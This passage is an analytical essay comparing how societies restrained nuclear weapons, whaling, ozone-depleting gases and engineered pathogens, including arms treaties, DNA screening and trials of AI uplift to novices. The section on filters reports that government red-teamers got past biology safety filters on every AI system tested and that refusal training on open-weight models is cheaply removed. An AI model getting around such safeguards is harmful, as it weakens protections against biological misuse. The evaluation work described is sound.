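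In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, 83% fewer than at the peak. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired weapons. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year to 9,745, partly because SIPRI revised its estimate for Russia. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert.

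When an arms treaty expires, its limits end at once, but deploying more weapons takes time. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States would need days or weeks to load stored weapons onto bombers, many months to add warheads to its submarines, and several years to refill 50 empty missile silos. If the United States and Russia both loaded as many weapons as they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double.

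China makes a new treaty harder. It has about 620 warheads, against roughly 3,700 usable American and 4,400 usable Russian ones, and it refuses to negotiate limits until the two larger powers cut their arsenals. If Washington insisted on matching Russia and China combined, while Moscow insisted on matching Washington, no set of numbers could satisfy both unless China had no warheads.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Before the meeting, Xi declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, 2026). The joint statement repeated the idea and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The analyst William Yang observes that China avoided committing itself to three-way negotiations (Cole, *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit*, 2026). The five recognised nuclear powers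 had used the same words as Xi in January 2022 (White House, *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races*, 2022). Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and within days Putin put his nuclear forces on a higher state of readiness.

### Testing and Iran

A treaty banning all nuclear tests has 188 signatures but has never taken effect, because nine countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Only North Korea is known to have tested since 1998, and its last test was in 2017 (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*). Governments have mostly obeyed the ban even though it does not yet legally bind them all, which is good evidence that restraint can hold without full agreement.

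The moratorium is now under strain. In 2025 Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, though Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, note that it was unclear whether he meant explosions. In 2026 the United States accused China of a very small secret test in June 2020. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says in the group's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the seismic data are inconclusive and that on-site inspections, which could help settle such cases, are unavailable until the treaty takes effect. A tester can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes an American experiment that used ordinary explosives and was meant to make such tests easier to detect.

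The NPT remains in force, but its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without a consensus text. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to American demands for references to Iran's nuclear programme. Under a consensus rule, one such dispute can block nearly 190 other countries, so the lack of a text is weaker evidence that the treaty is decaying than a withdrawal would be.

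Iran could leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (Euronews, 2026) reports that members of its parliament debated doing so in November 2026. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Naharnet) reports that in the same month Iran told the UN's nuclear inspectors that talks on resuming their work could not go ahead while the United States threatened to attack Iranian nuclear sites. The threats are meant to keep Iran from building a bomb, but they also give it a reason to want one and an excuse to keep inspectors out.

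Repeated lapses in restraint matter even if each is temporary. Suppose restraint fails for ten years in every fifty, and the hazard rate of nuclear war is 1% a year during the lapses and zero otherwise. Each lapse adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard. Over 500 years the chance of avoiding war would be about 37%, and it would keep shrinking towards zero if the lapses continued.

### Dates, damage and the war that has not happened

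| Fact | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Widely available | Never to small groups; nine states have them |
| First serious harm | August 1945 |
| Restraint measurably reduced harm | 1964, when fallout began to decline; no date for the risk of war |
| Damage in between | 110,000 to 210,000 deaths in Japan, and perhaps several hundred thousand later deaths from fallout |

The restraint lag was about 19 years if counted from Hiroshima, or ten if counted from 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb sickened Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The number of deaths from fallout is uncertain. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which campaigns against the weapons, estimated in 1991 that tests in the air would cause 430,000 fatal cancers by 2000, assuming that risk is proportional to dose even when doses are tiny.

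No private group or individual is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon in the eighty-one years since 1945, which counts against the premise that destructive tools keep reaching smaller groups. The exception is narrow, however, because nuclear weapons require fissile material, which is hard to make and easy to guard.

Past deaths also greatly understate the danger. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) calculated that smoke from a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than 5 billion people. Other researchers dispute how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. If the estimate is right, even a 0.1% yearly chance of such a war means an average of more than 5 million deaths a year, many times the toll of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

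## Whaling and the ozone layer: two shared resources, two outcomes

In the twentieth century, whalers killed most of the world's large whales, and manufacturers released gases that thinned the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Nobody owned the whales or the ozone layer. A whaler who caught fewer whales left more for his rivals, and a country that gave up the gases paid for a benefit that went to everyone. Governments first tried to regulate whaling in the 1930s and took half a century to stop most of it. They agreed to limit the gases 13 years after two chemists warned about them.

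### Cannon, factory ship and quota

For centuries, whalers in rowing boats could hunt only slow species, mostly those that floated when dead. Blue and fin whales were too fast, and they sank. In the 1860s a Norwegian, Svend Foyn, mounted a cannon on a small steamship. The cannon fired a harpoon with an explosive head and a line attached. Crews later pumped air into the carcasses to keep them afloat. Between 1900 and mid-1962, according to Boston magazine's *New Bedford Scientist*, industrial whalers killed as many sperm whales as earlier whalers had killed in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined.

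At first the steamships towed whales to shore stations, where a government could demand a licence and set conditions. From 1925, factory ships with a ramp in the stern could haul whole whales aboard and boil them down for oil on the high seas. In the 1930–31 season, whalers killed more than 29,000 blue whales in the Antarctic and produced so much oil that its price collapsed.

The companies then agreed to limit their output, counting whales by the oil they yielded. One blue whale unit equalled one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Governments kept this unit in the 1946 convention that created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), and for years they allowed about 16,000 units each Antarctic season.

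A blue whale counted as much toward the quota as two fin whales but took only one chase, so crews shot any blue whale they met, however few were left. The more common fin whales kept the fleets in business while blue whales disappeared.

The quota also encouraged fleets to race, because it was a single total for all of them and the season closed when they reached it. Suppose two fleets with ten catcher boats each are competing for 10,000 units. If one adds five boats, its share rises from 5,000 units to 6,000. When the other does the same, both are back to 5,000 and each has five more boats to pay for. The Antarctic season shrank from about four months in 1946–47 to about two in the early 1950s. This was a coordination failure, since the fleets could have caught as many whales with fewer boats. The whaling countries did not divide the quota among themselves until 1962, when blue whales were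 already scarce.

The killing itself is harder to classify as a coordination failure. In 1973 the Canadian mathematician Colin Clark pointed out that because whales breed so slowly, wiping them out can be more profitable than conserving them. For example, a stock of 75,000 whales that could supply 2,000 a year indefinitely, each worth $10,000, would earn $20 million a year if hunted sustainably. Killing them all would raise $750 million, which would earn $37.5 million a year at 5% interest. This calculation ignores the cost of finding the last whales, but it suggests that better cooperation among whalers might have reduced the number of boats without saving the whales.

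### Rules that members could refuse

The IWC needed a three-quarters majority to change its catch limits, and any member that objected to a change within 90 days was exempt from it. Members could also leave, as Norway and the Netherlands did in 1959 during a dispute over quotas. The inspectors on each factory ship worked for the ship's own government.

*Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) estimates that industrial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales worldwide between 1900 and 1999. It attributes 534,204 of these kills to the Soviet Union and finds that the government hid a third of them from the International Whaling Commission. In the Southern Hemisphere, Soviet fleets reported killing 2,710 humpbacks but killed nearly 18 times as many, according to Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century*. Soviet planners rewarded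 crews for exceeding production targets, even though the country had little use for much of the catch. The false figures also misled scientists trying to estimate how many whales were left.

Most of the Soviet cheating ended after 1972, when whaling countries began to carry one another's observers. That year a United Nations conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, but the IWC did not adopt it. By then vegetable oils had replaced most whale oil, and Britain and the Netherlands had stopped whaling in the Antarctic. Over the next decade many countries with no whaling industry joined the IWC. In 1982 it voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial quotas at zero from 1986.

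Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to shut its boats out of American fishing grounds, but it kept killing whales under an exemption for research. It left the commission in 2019 and now hunts commercially in its own waters. Norway has hunted commercially under its objection since 1993. Even so, catches other than those by indigenous communities fell from more than 10,000 a year in the early 1980s to several hundred by the end of the 1980s.

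Recovery since then has been uneven. Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that humpbacks in the western South Atlantic had grown from about 450 in the 1950s to about 25,000, close to their number before whaling. Antarctic blue whales once numbered roughly 240,000. Their population grew from a few hundred in the early 1970s to about 2,300 in the late 1990s, still only about 1% of the original. About 400 North Atlantic right whales are left, and the main dangers to them today are ships and fishing gear.

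### From spray cans to Montreal

Around 1930, manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a safer alternative to the poisonous or flammable gases in refrigerators. After the Second World War, they also used them in spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way.

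Although nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, American shoppers bought fewer spray cans, and by about 1980 the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had banned CFCs in most of them. These bans are some of the best evidence against the premise that people restrain a technology only after it has done harm. But spray cans were easy to replace. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was again close to its 1974 level.

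In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that promised research and cooperation but no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Chemists had not predicted this Antarctic "ozone hole". *Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries* attributes it to crossing a threshold beyond which chlorine set off chain reactions on icy clouds above the pole.

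In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Aircraft measurements that firmly linked the ozone hole to chlorine came out only after they had signed. The negotiators acted on a theory and a hole that was still unexplained, earlier than Collingridge's dilemma would suggest.

The first limits on CFCs, agreed in Montreal in 1987, were too weak. In London in 1990, governments decided to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. Harry Slaper and colleagues calculated in 1996 that skin cancer in the United States and north-western Europe would have quadrupled by 2100 without any treaty and doubled under the 1987 terms. Under the rules agreed by 1992, they calculated, the increase would peak at about 10% around the middle of the century.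 Later amendments covered more chemicals. The 2016 Kigali amendment limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases.

The Montreal Protocol also has a better rule for changing its limits than the IWC does. Once the treaty covers a chemical, members can speed up the cuts by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, and the result binds even the members that voted against it.

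### Catching the cheats

By 2010 the treaty had banned nearly all production of CFC-11, which factories had used to make insulating foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the gas was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. They calculated that someone had been releasing an extra 13,000 tonnes a year since about 2012, probably in eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 other scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions were back to about their earlier level.

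The violation lasted about seven years. By the time scientists discovered it, it had affected the ozone layer very little, according to *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*. But most CFC-11 in foam leaks out over decades. If the factories had put much more of it into foam and taken another ten years to stop, the Antarctic recovery would have come about two years later.

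Soviet whalers could deceive the IWC for decades because outsiders had to rely on what the fleets reported. A CFC producer cannot hide the gas once it escapes, because it mixes through the whole atmosphere and anyone with a good enough instrument can measure it. But measuring emissions does not by itself stop them. In November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reported that members were still discussing a gap between official and observed emissions of another gas, HFC-23. Members asked for more analysis but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

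### Is the ozone layer recovering?

The treaty has ended the use of 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. Ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the UN-sponsored 2022 scientific assessment cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

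The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades (WMO (2026)). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years, because unusually strong winds around the pole kept the air cold enough for the reactions that destroy ozone. It averaged 25 million square kilometres, and would have been about 3.5 million larger at the chlorine levels of 2000 (NOAA (2026)).

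The largest known gap in the treaty is an exemption for feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of feedstocks would leak and that production would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the leak at 3.6%, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the same study's finding that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. If this continues, recovery outside the polar regions could come 7 years late (range 6 to 11). The treaty's members considered the exemption in November 2025 but postponed a decision (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025).

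### Barrett's treaty that enforces itself

No authority above states can make them keep a treaty. Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that a treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by cheating or leaving, and that the other members would actually carry out any punishment.

A simple version of his model shows how hard this is. Suppose 100 countries each produce a harmful gas. Stopping costs a country 5 and benefits every country, including itself, by 2. If all of them stop, each gains 195, but a country that stops alone loses 3.

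Suppose three countries sign a treaty. Each gains 6 − 5 = 1. If one leaves, the other two would each lose 1 by continuing to cooperate, so they stop, and the country that left gets nothing. That threat is believable, so the treaty holds. A treaty of four does not hold. Each member gains 3, but a country that leaves gains 6 because the remaining three still do better by cooperating. The stable treaty therefore has three members and produces 3% of the possible benefit.

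Trade restrictions can change this. Suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and a country loses 0.1 for each lost trading partner. When few countries have joined, joining is even less attractive, because it means losing trade with all the non-members. Once 65 of the other 99 have joined, a country gains by joining, and the gain grows with each new member. If all 100 are members, a country that leaves saves 3 but loses 9.9.

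The Montreal Protocol banned trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so no country risked being bound by a treaty with only a few members.

The United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, did not need the threat. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion by cutting its own. These estimates reach far into the future and may be badly wrong, but even a tenth of the lower one is more than six times the cost.

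Phasing out CFCs cost little because the chemical industry could make substitutes. A few companies produced nearly all the world's CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and it could hope to sell the replacements. In 1986 it dropped its opposition to international limits.

Poorer countries had contributed little to the problem and wanted affordable refrigerators. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their additional costs. Its first budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined, which both soon did. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for the next three years.

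Whaling had few of these advantages. By the late 1950s only five countries ran the Antarctic fleets, so having few producers was not enough by itself. The states that set the quotas also profited from the hunt. Nobody paid a fleet to stay in port, and any whale that one country spared could be killed by another. The IWC had no way to keep new fleets out of the ocean, unlike the villagers Ostrom studied, who could keep strangers off their pasture. Trade pressure came late and only from the United States, which lost its leverage over Japan once it had closed its own waters to foreign boats anyway.

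### Was the ozone problem simply easier?

Perhaps the treaty's design contributed little to its success. If the largest country gains from acting alone and industry can sell a substitute, almost any agreement might work.

The American figures support this explanation, but they do not explain why China and India, which had much less to gain and planned to use far more CFCs, also joined. Regulation also helped produce the substitutes. DuPont cut back its research on them around 1980, when new limits looked unlikely, and resumed it when they looked likely. In whaling, cheap vegetable oil led several countries to quit, but the Soviet Union and Japan carried on for decades with ships they had already paid for.

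Fur seals offer a closer comparison with whales, since both breed slowly and swim in waters nobody owns. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada) signed a treaty that banned hunting fur seals at sea. The Americans and Russians, who owned the main breeding islands, gave Japan and Canada a share of the skins taken there, and all four parties refused to import skins from seals killed at sea. The herd on the American islands grew several-fold over the next thirty years. Payments and trade rules can therefore protect a wild animal on the high seas. Seals are easier to protect than whales, though, because they breed ashore on islands that a government can guard.

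The Kigali Amendment is a harder test of the treaty's design. HFCs warm the climate, so a country that gives them up pays for a benefit that mostly goes to others, and no large state has as strong a reason to act alone as the United States had with CFCs. WMO reports that 164 parties had ratified the amendment by September 2025. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). One year's fall is early evidence, and this case was not especially hard either, because alternatives to HFCs were already on sale.

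The ozone treaty probably began so soon because the economics were favourable, but its trade rules and payments are a much better explanation of why every country joined. A well-designed whaling treaty might have saved many whales, but judging by Clark's arithmetic, someone would have had to pay the whalers to stop.

### How long each restraint took

| Fact | Whaling | Ozone-depleting gases |
|---|---|---|
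| Widely available | 1880s for the harpoon cannon, late 1920s for factory ships | 1950s |
| First serious harm | 1910s, when humpbacks became scarce around South Georgia | About 1980 |
| Restraint measurably reduced harm | 1986, with partial reductions from the early 1970s | About 2000, when chlorine over the Antarctic peaked |
| Damage in between | Most of the 2.9 million whales, with several species down by more than 90% | A yearly hole over the Antarctic, thinner ozone elsewhere, and extra skin cancers for decades to come |

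The restraint lag was about 70 years for whaling and about 20 for the ozone layer. Chemistry accounted for roughly half of the 20 years. Global emissions began to fall around 1990, but the gases already in the air took years to reach the stratosphere. Some of them last for a century, so even an immediate ban in 1985 would not have ended the harm quickly.

The United States, Japan, Norway and the Soviet Union took part in both negotiations during the 1980s. Each country's officials, voters and evolved psychology were the same in both, so generally slow institutions cannot explain why agreement on one problem took more than three times as long as on the other. The speed of agreement depended much more on who would lose from restraint and who would benefit.

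Neither problem threatened civilisation immediately. The loss of the whales did little damage to national economies. Unrestricted CFC use would have been far more dangerous. Paul Newman and colleagues calculated in 2009 that it would have destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. But the danger would have grown over decades, so governments had time to sign a treaty that was too weak and then strengthen it repeatedly.

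## Engineered pathogens, from Asilomar to 2026

An epidemic might not leave governments decades to strengthen a weak treaty, as the thinning of the ozone layer did. Covid-19 reached more than a hundred countries within about ten weeks of China's first report. An engineered pathogen, a virus or bacterium whose genes people have deliberately altered or built, could spread as quickly, and scientists publish much of the relevant knowledge. People who fear that a small group could end civilisation are therefore usually thinking of this technology. Scientists and governments also tried to limit it unusually early.

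### A pause before any harm

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to give a human gut bacterium genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain kinds of gene splicing.

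About 150 people, most of them scientists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They replaced the pause with rules that required more secure laboratories for experiments that seemed riskier. For many experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines in 1976.

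As far as anyone knows, no laboratory broke the pause. The pause came before anyone had been hurt, so Asilomar is an exception to the premise that people restrain a technology only after a disaster. But it was an easy case because few laboratories had the necessary skill, most of them depended on public grants, and companies were not yet selling products. The risks also turned out to be smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared, and the rules became looser from the late 1970s. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, and the guidelines bound only laboratories that took federal money.

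Later pauses have been harder to agree on. In 2011 two research groups reported making bird flu spread between ferrets, and flu researchers then stopped such work for about a year. The US government withheld money from some similar experiments between 2014 and 2017. Many virologists objected because they thought the research would help predict pandemics.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against building "mirror" bacteria, made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, because immune systems might not recognise them. Some of the scientists had been working towards such organisms and gave up the goal. The group thought nobody could build one for at least a decade, so the warning came at an even earlier stage of the technology than Asilomar did. The unilateralist's curse still applies, because one laboratory that disagreed could make the others' restraint pointless.

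### A treaty without inspectors

During the Second World War, Japanese army units deliberately spread plague and other diseases in China, killing at least thousands of people and perhaps far more. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also had biological weapons programmes.

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a Soviet promise. The United States had nuclear weapons for deterrence, and a cheap means of mass killing would mostly have helped weaker countries. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, but it provided for no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where either country may have a veto.

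The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines. By some estimates, the whole programme employed up to 60,000 people. In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the programme's size only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

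Outsiders could not measure the Soviet Union's hidden weapons programme the way chemists measure CFCs in the air. Vaccine and weapons factories use similar equipment, and a tiny sample of a pathogen can grow into a large supply, so inspectors may find no stockpile to count. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Its members began negotiating an inspection system in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets.

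### What small groups have done

In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated food with salmonella at ten restaurants in The Dalles, Oregon, hoping to keep other residents from voting in a county election. The attack made 751 people ill and sent 45 to hospital, but nobody died. Health officials at first suspected careless food handling. They learned that the contamination was deliberate about a year later, after Rajneesh fell out with his deputies and publicly accused them.

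Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that had looked for uranium in Australia, had trained scientists. It tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin several times in the early 1990s, but no death is known to have resulted. Its anthrax was a harmless strain used in vaccines. By contrast, its attacks with sarin, a nerve gas, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 22 people, counting two who died years later, and injured thousands.

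In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five of them died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council review found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the deadliest of these biological attacks was the work of a trained specialist with a career to lose, the kind of person Amodei thinks is least likely to attack.

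These groups killed far fewer people with biological weapons than Aum did with a chemical weapon. But none of them used a disease that spreads easily from person to person, so their record provides little evidence about a weapon that does.

### The barrier of practical skill

The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the book that Clancy draws on. She argued that information had never been the main obstacle. Living things are fragile and variable, and a procedure that works in one laboratory can fail in the next for reasons nobody can identify. Scientists learn to cope by practising beside experienced colleagues, and what they learn is called tacit knowledge because much of it is never written down. When Soviet managers moved production of a weapon to a new plant, they had to send experienced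 staff as well as written instructions.

Secrecy slowed learning further, because people who hide their work cannot ask outsiders why it is failing. If she is right, the 1972 treaty may have done more good than its lack of inspectors suggests, because outlawing biological weapons forced anyone who wanted them to work in worse conditions.

Critics reply that technology is removing the need for skill. Reading a human genome cost around $100 million in 2001 and costs less than $1,000 today. Scientists can buy kits and services for work they once had to master, and they order DNA by post instead of assembling it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who work at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection against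 them.

Automation could also lower the barrier. Scientists in Shanghai have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the machines. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people still built and stocked the laboratory and fixed some breakdowns. The demonstrations did not involve living cells, and they do not show that a novice could do dangerous work there.

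A small gain in skill can matter more than it seems when a project has many stages. If a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of five stages, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. If help raises the chance at each stage to 65%, the chance of completing all five rises to about 12%, nearly four times as high.

### Does AI help novices?

At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* described existing studies of AI and biological risk as early and often speculative. In controlled trials since then, AI has helped much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work.

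*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based problems. Those with language models were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so many novices were not getting as much from the models as they could have.

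The largest laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave half of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet. The models ran without their usual biological safety filters. Over eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks resembling those needed to build a virus, using a harmless substitute.

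Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance, and so few people succeeded that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. But both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, and those with AI found it less helpful as the weeks went by.

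A later analysis weakens this apparently strong support for Ouagrham-Gormley. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. In one task, Hong's team had counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that poor hands-on skill had stopped most of the rest. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had followed a plan that could have worked. The success rate at the bench might therefore have been as high as 41% instead of 21%, and much of the failure came from bad advice.

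Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Better advice might not have produced more successes, because the 29 may have been the more capable participants anyway. Repeating the trial with current models would show how much of the barrier was skill.

Researchers struggle to run trials like this fast enough to keep up with new AI models. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, one of the trial's senior authors noted that four new leading models came out during the trial. He also warned that it covered only one danger, a novice working alone. AI might help a team of experts far more, and a trial of that would be much harder to run.

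### Filters on AI models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tries to get past the filters that stop AI systems from answering dangerous biological requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that its testers succeeded with every system they tested, though the effort required has grown. One system's filters took an expert ten minutes to get past, while those of another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

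Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are much harder to protect. Users can cheaply remove a model's training to refuse, and the developer cannot repair or recall a copy that someone has downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute put these models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Filters on closed models therefore delay misuse by perhaps that long, which helps only if people use the time to prepare, for example by making dangerous materials harder to buy.

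### Checking DNA orders

A person who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs physical DNA, and specialised companies make most of it. Since 2009 many of them have voluntarily compared orders with lists of dangerous sequences and checked who is buying. Bostrom preferred this kind of narrow control to watching everybody.

Screening costs money, so a company that skips it can undercut one that screens. The two companies in the earlier example of racing had the same problem, and a reliable penalty would solve it here too. Major American DNA companies have endorsed a law that would cover the whole US market. They would lose little under it if their rivals had to pay the same costs.

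The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after a presidential deadline. It will take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. Desktop machines that print DNA must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years.

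Private buyers are exempt, just as laboratories without federal grants were exempt from the rules that followed Asilomar. This exemption matters because someone planning an attack would probably not apply for a grant. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to everyone, but neither had become law when NTI published its analysis on 12 November. A future president could also revise the policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues more broadly that American biosecurity tools have not kept pace with technology.

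Companies in other countries could still sell unscreened DNA, though Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies may adopt American standards without a treaty because they want to sell to American customers. The ozone treaty used access to trade in a similar way, and it worked partly because its members made up such a large share of the market.

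Campaigners do not expect complete coverage soon. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and enough secrecy to make the providers that fail hard to identify, because an attacker needs only one.

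AI design tools create a further problem because they can produce dangerous sequences that do not resemble any on a list. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes an experimental method from Google DeepMind for hiding a mark in the proteins its software designs. A DNA company could look for the mark, but this helps only if the designer used a tool that adds one.

### What forecasters expect

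The forecasts Clancy used came from a tournament in which 170 people debated the greatest risks to humanity. Half were specialists, and half were "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on short-term questions. One question was whether a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, now over 80 million people, within five years. These were the median answers after the debates.

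| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Domain experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

Converted to yearly risks, the experts' answers imply about 0.36% a year between 2030 and 2050, and the superforecasters' about 0.06%. After 2050, both imply about 0.05%. The experts therefore expected a couple of dangerous decades followed by a safer period. These rates are approximate because medians from separate questions need not fit together exactly.

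Views about engineering explain only part of the gap. For a non-engineered pathogen, the experts gave 8.14% by 2100 and the superforecasters 3.62%, a ratio almost as large. The experts seem to have been more worried about pandemics in general. People who fear pandemics may be more likely to study them. Specialists can also imagine specific ways a pandemic could happen, while superforecasters tend to start from how often such events have happened. Neither approach is obviously better for forecasting an event with no precedent.

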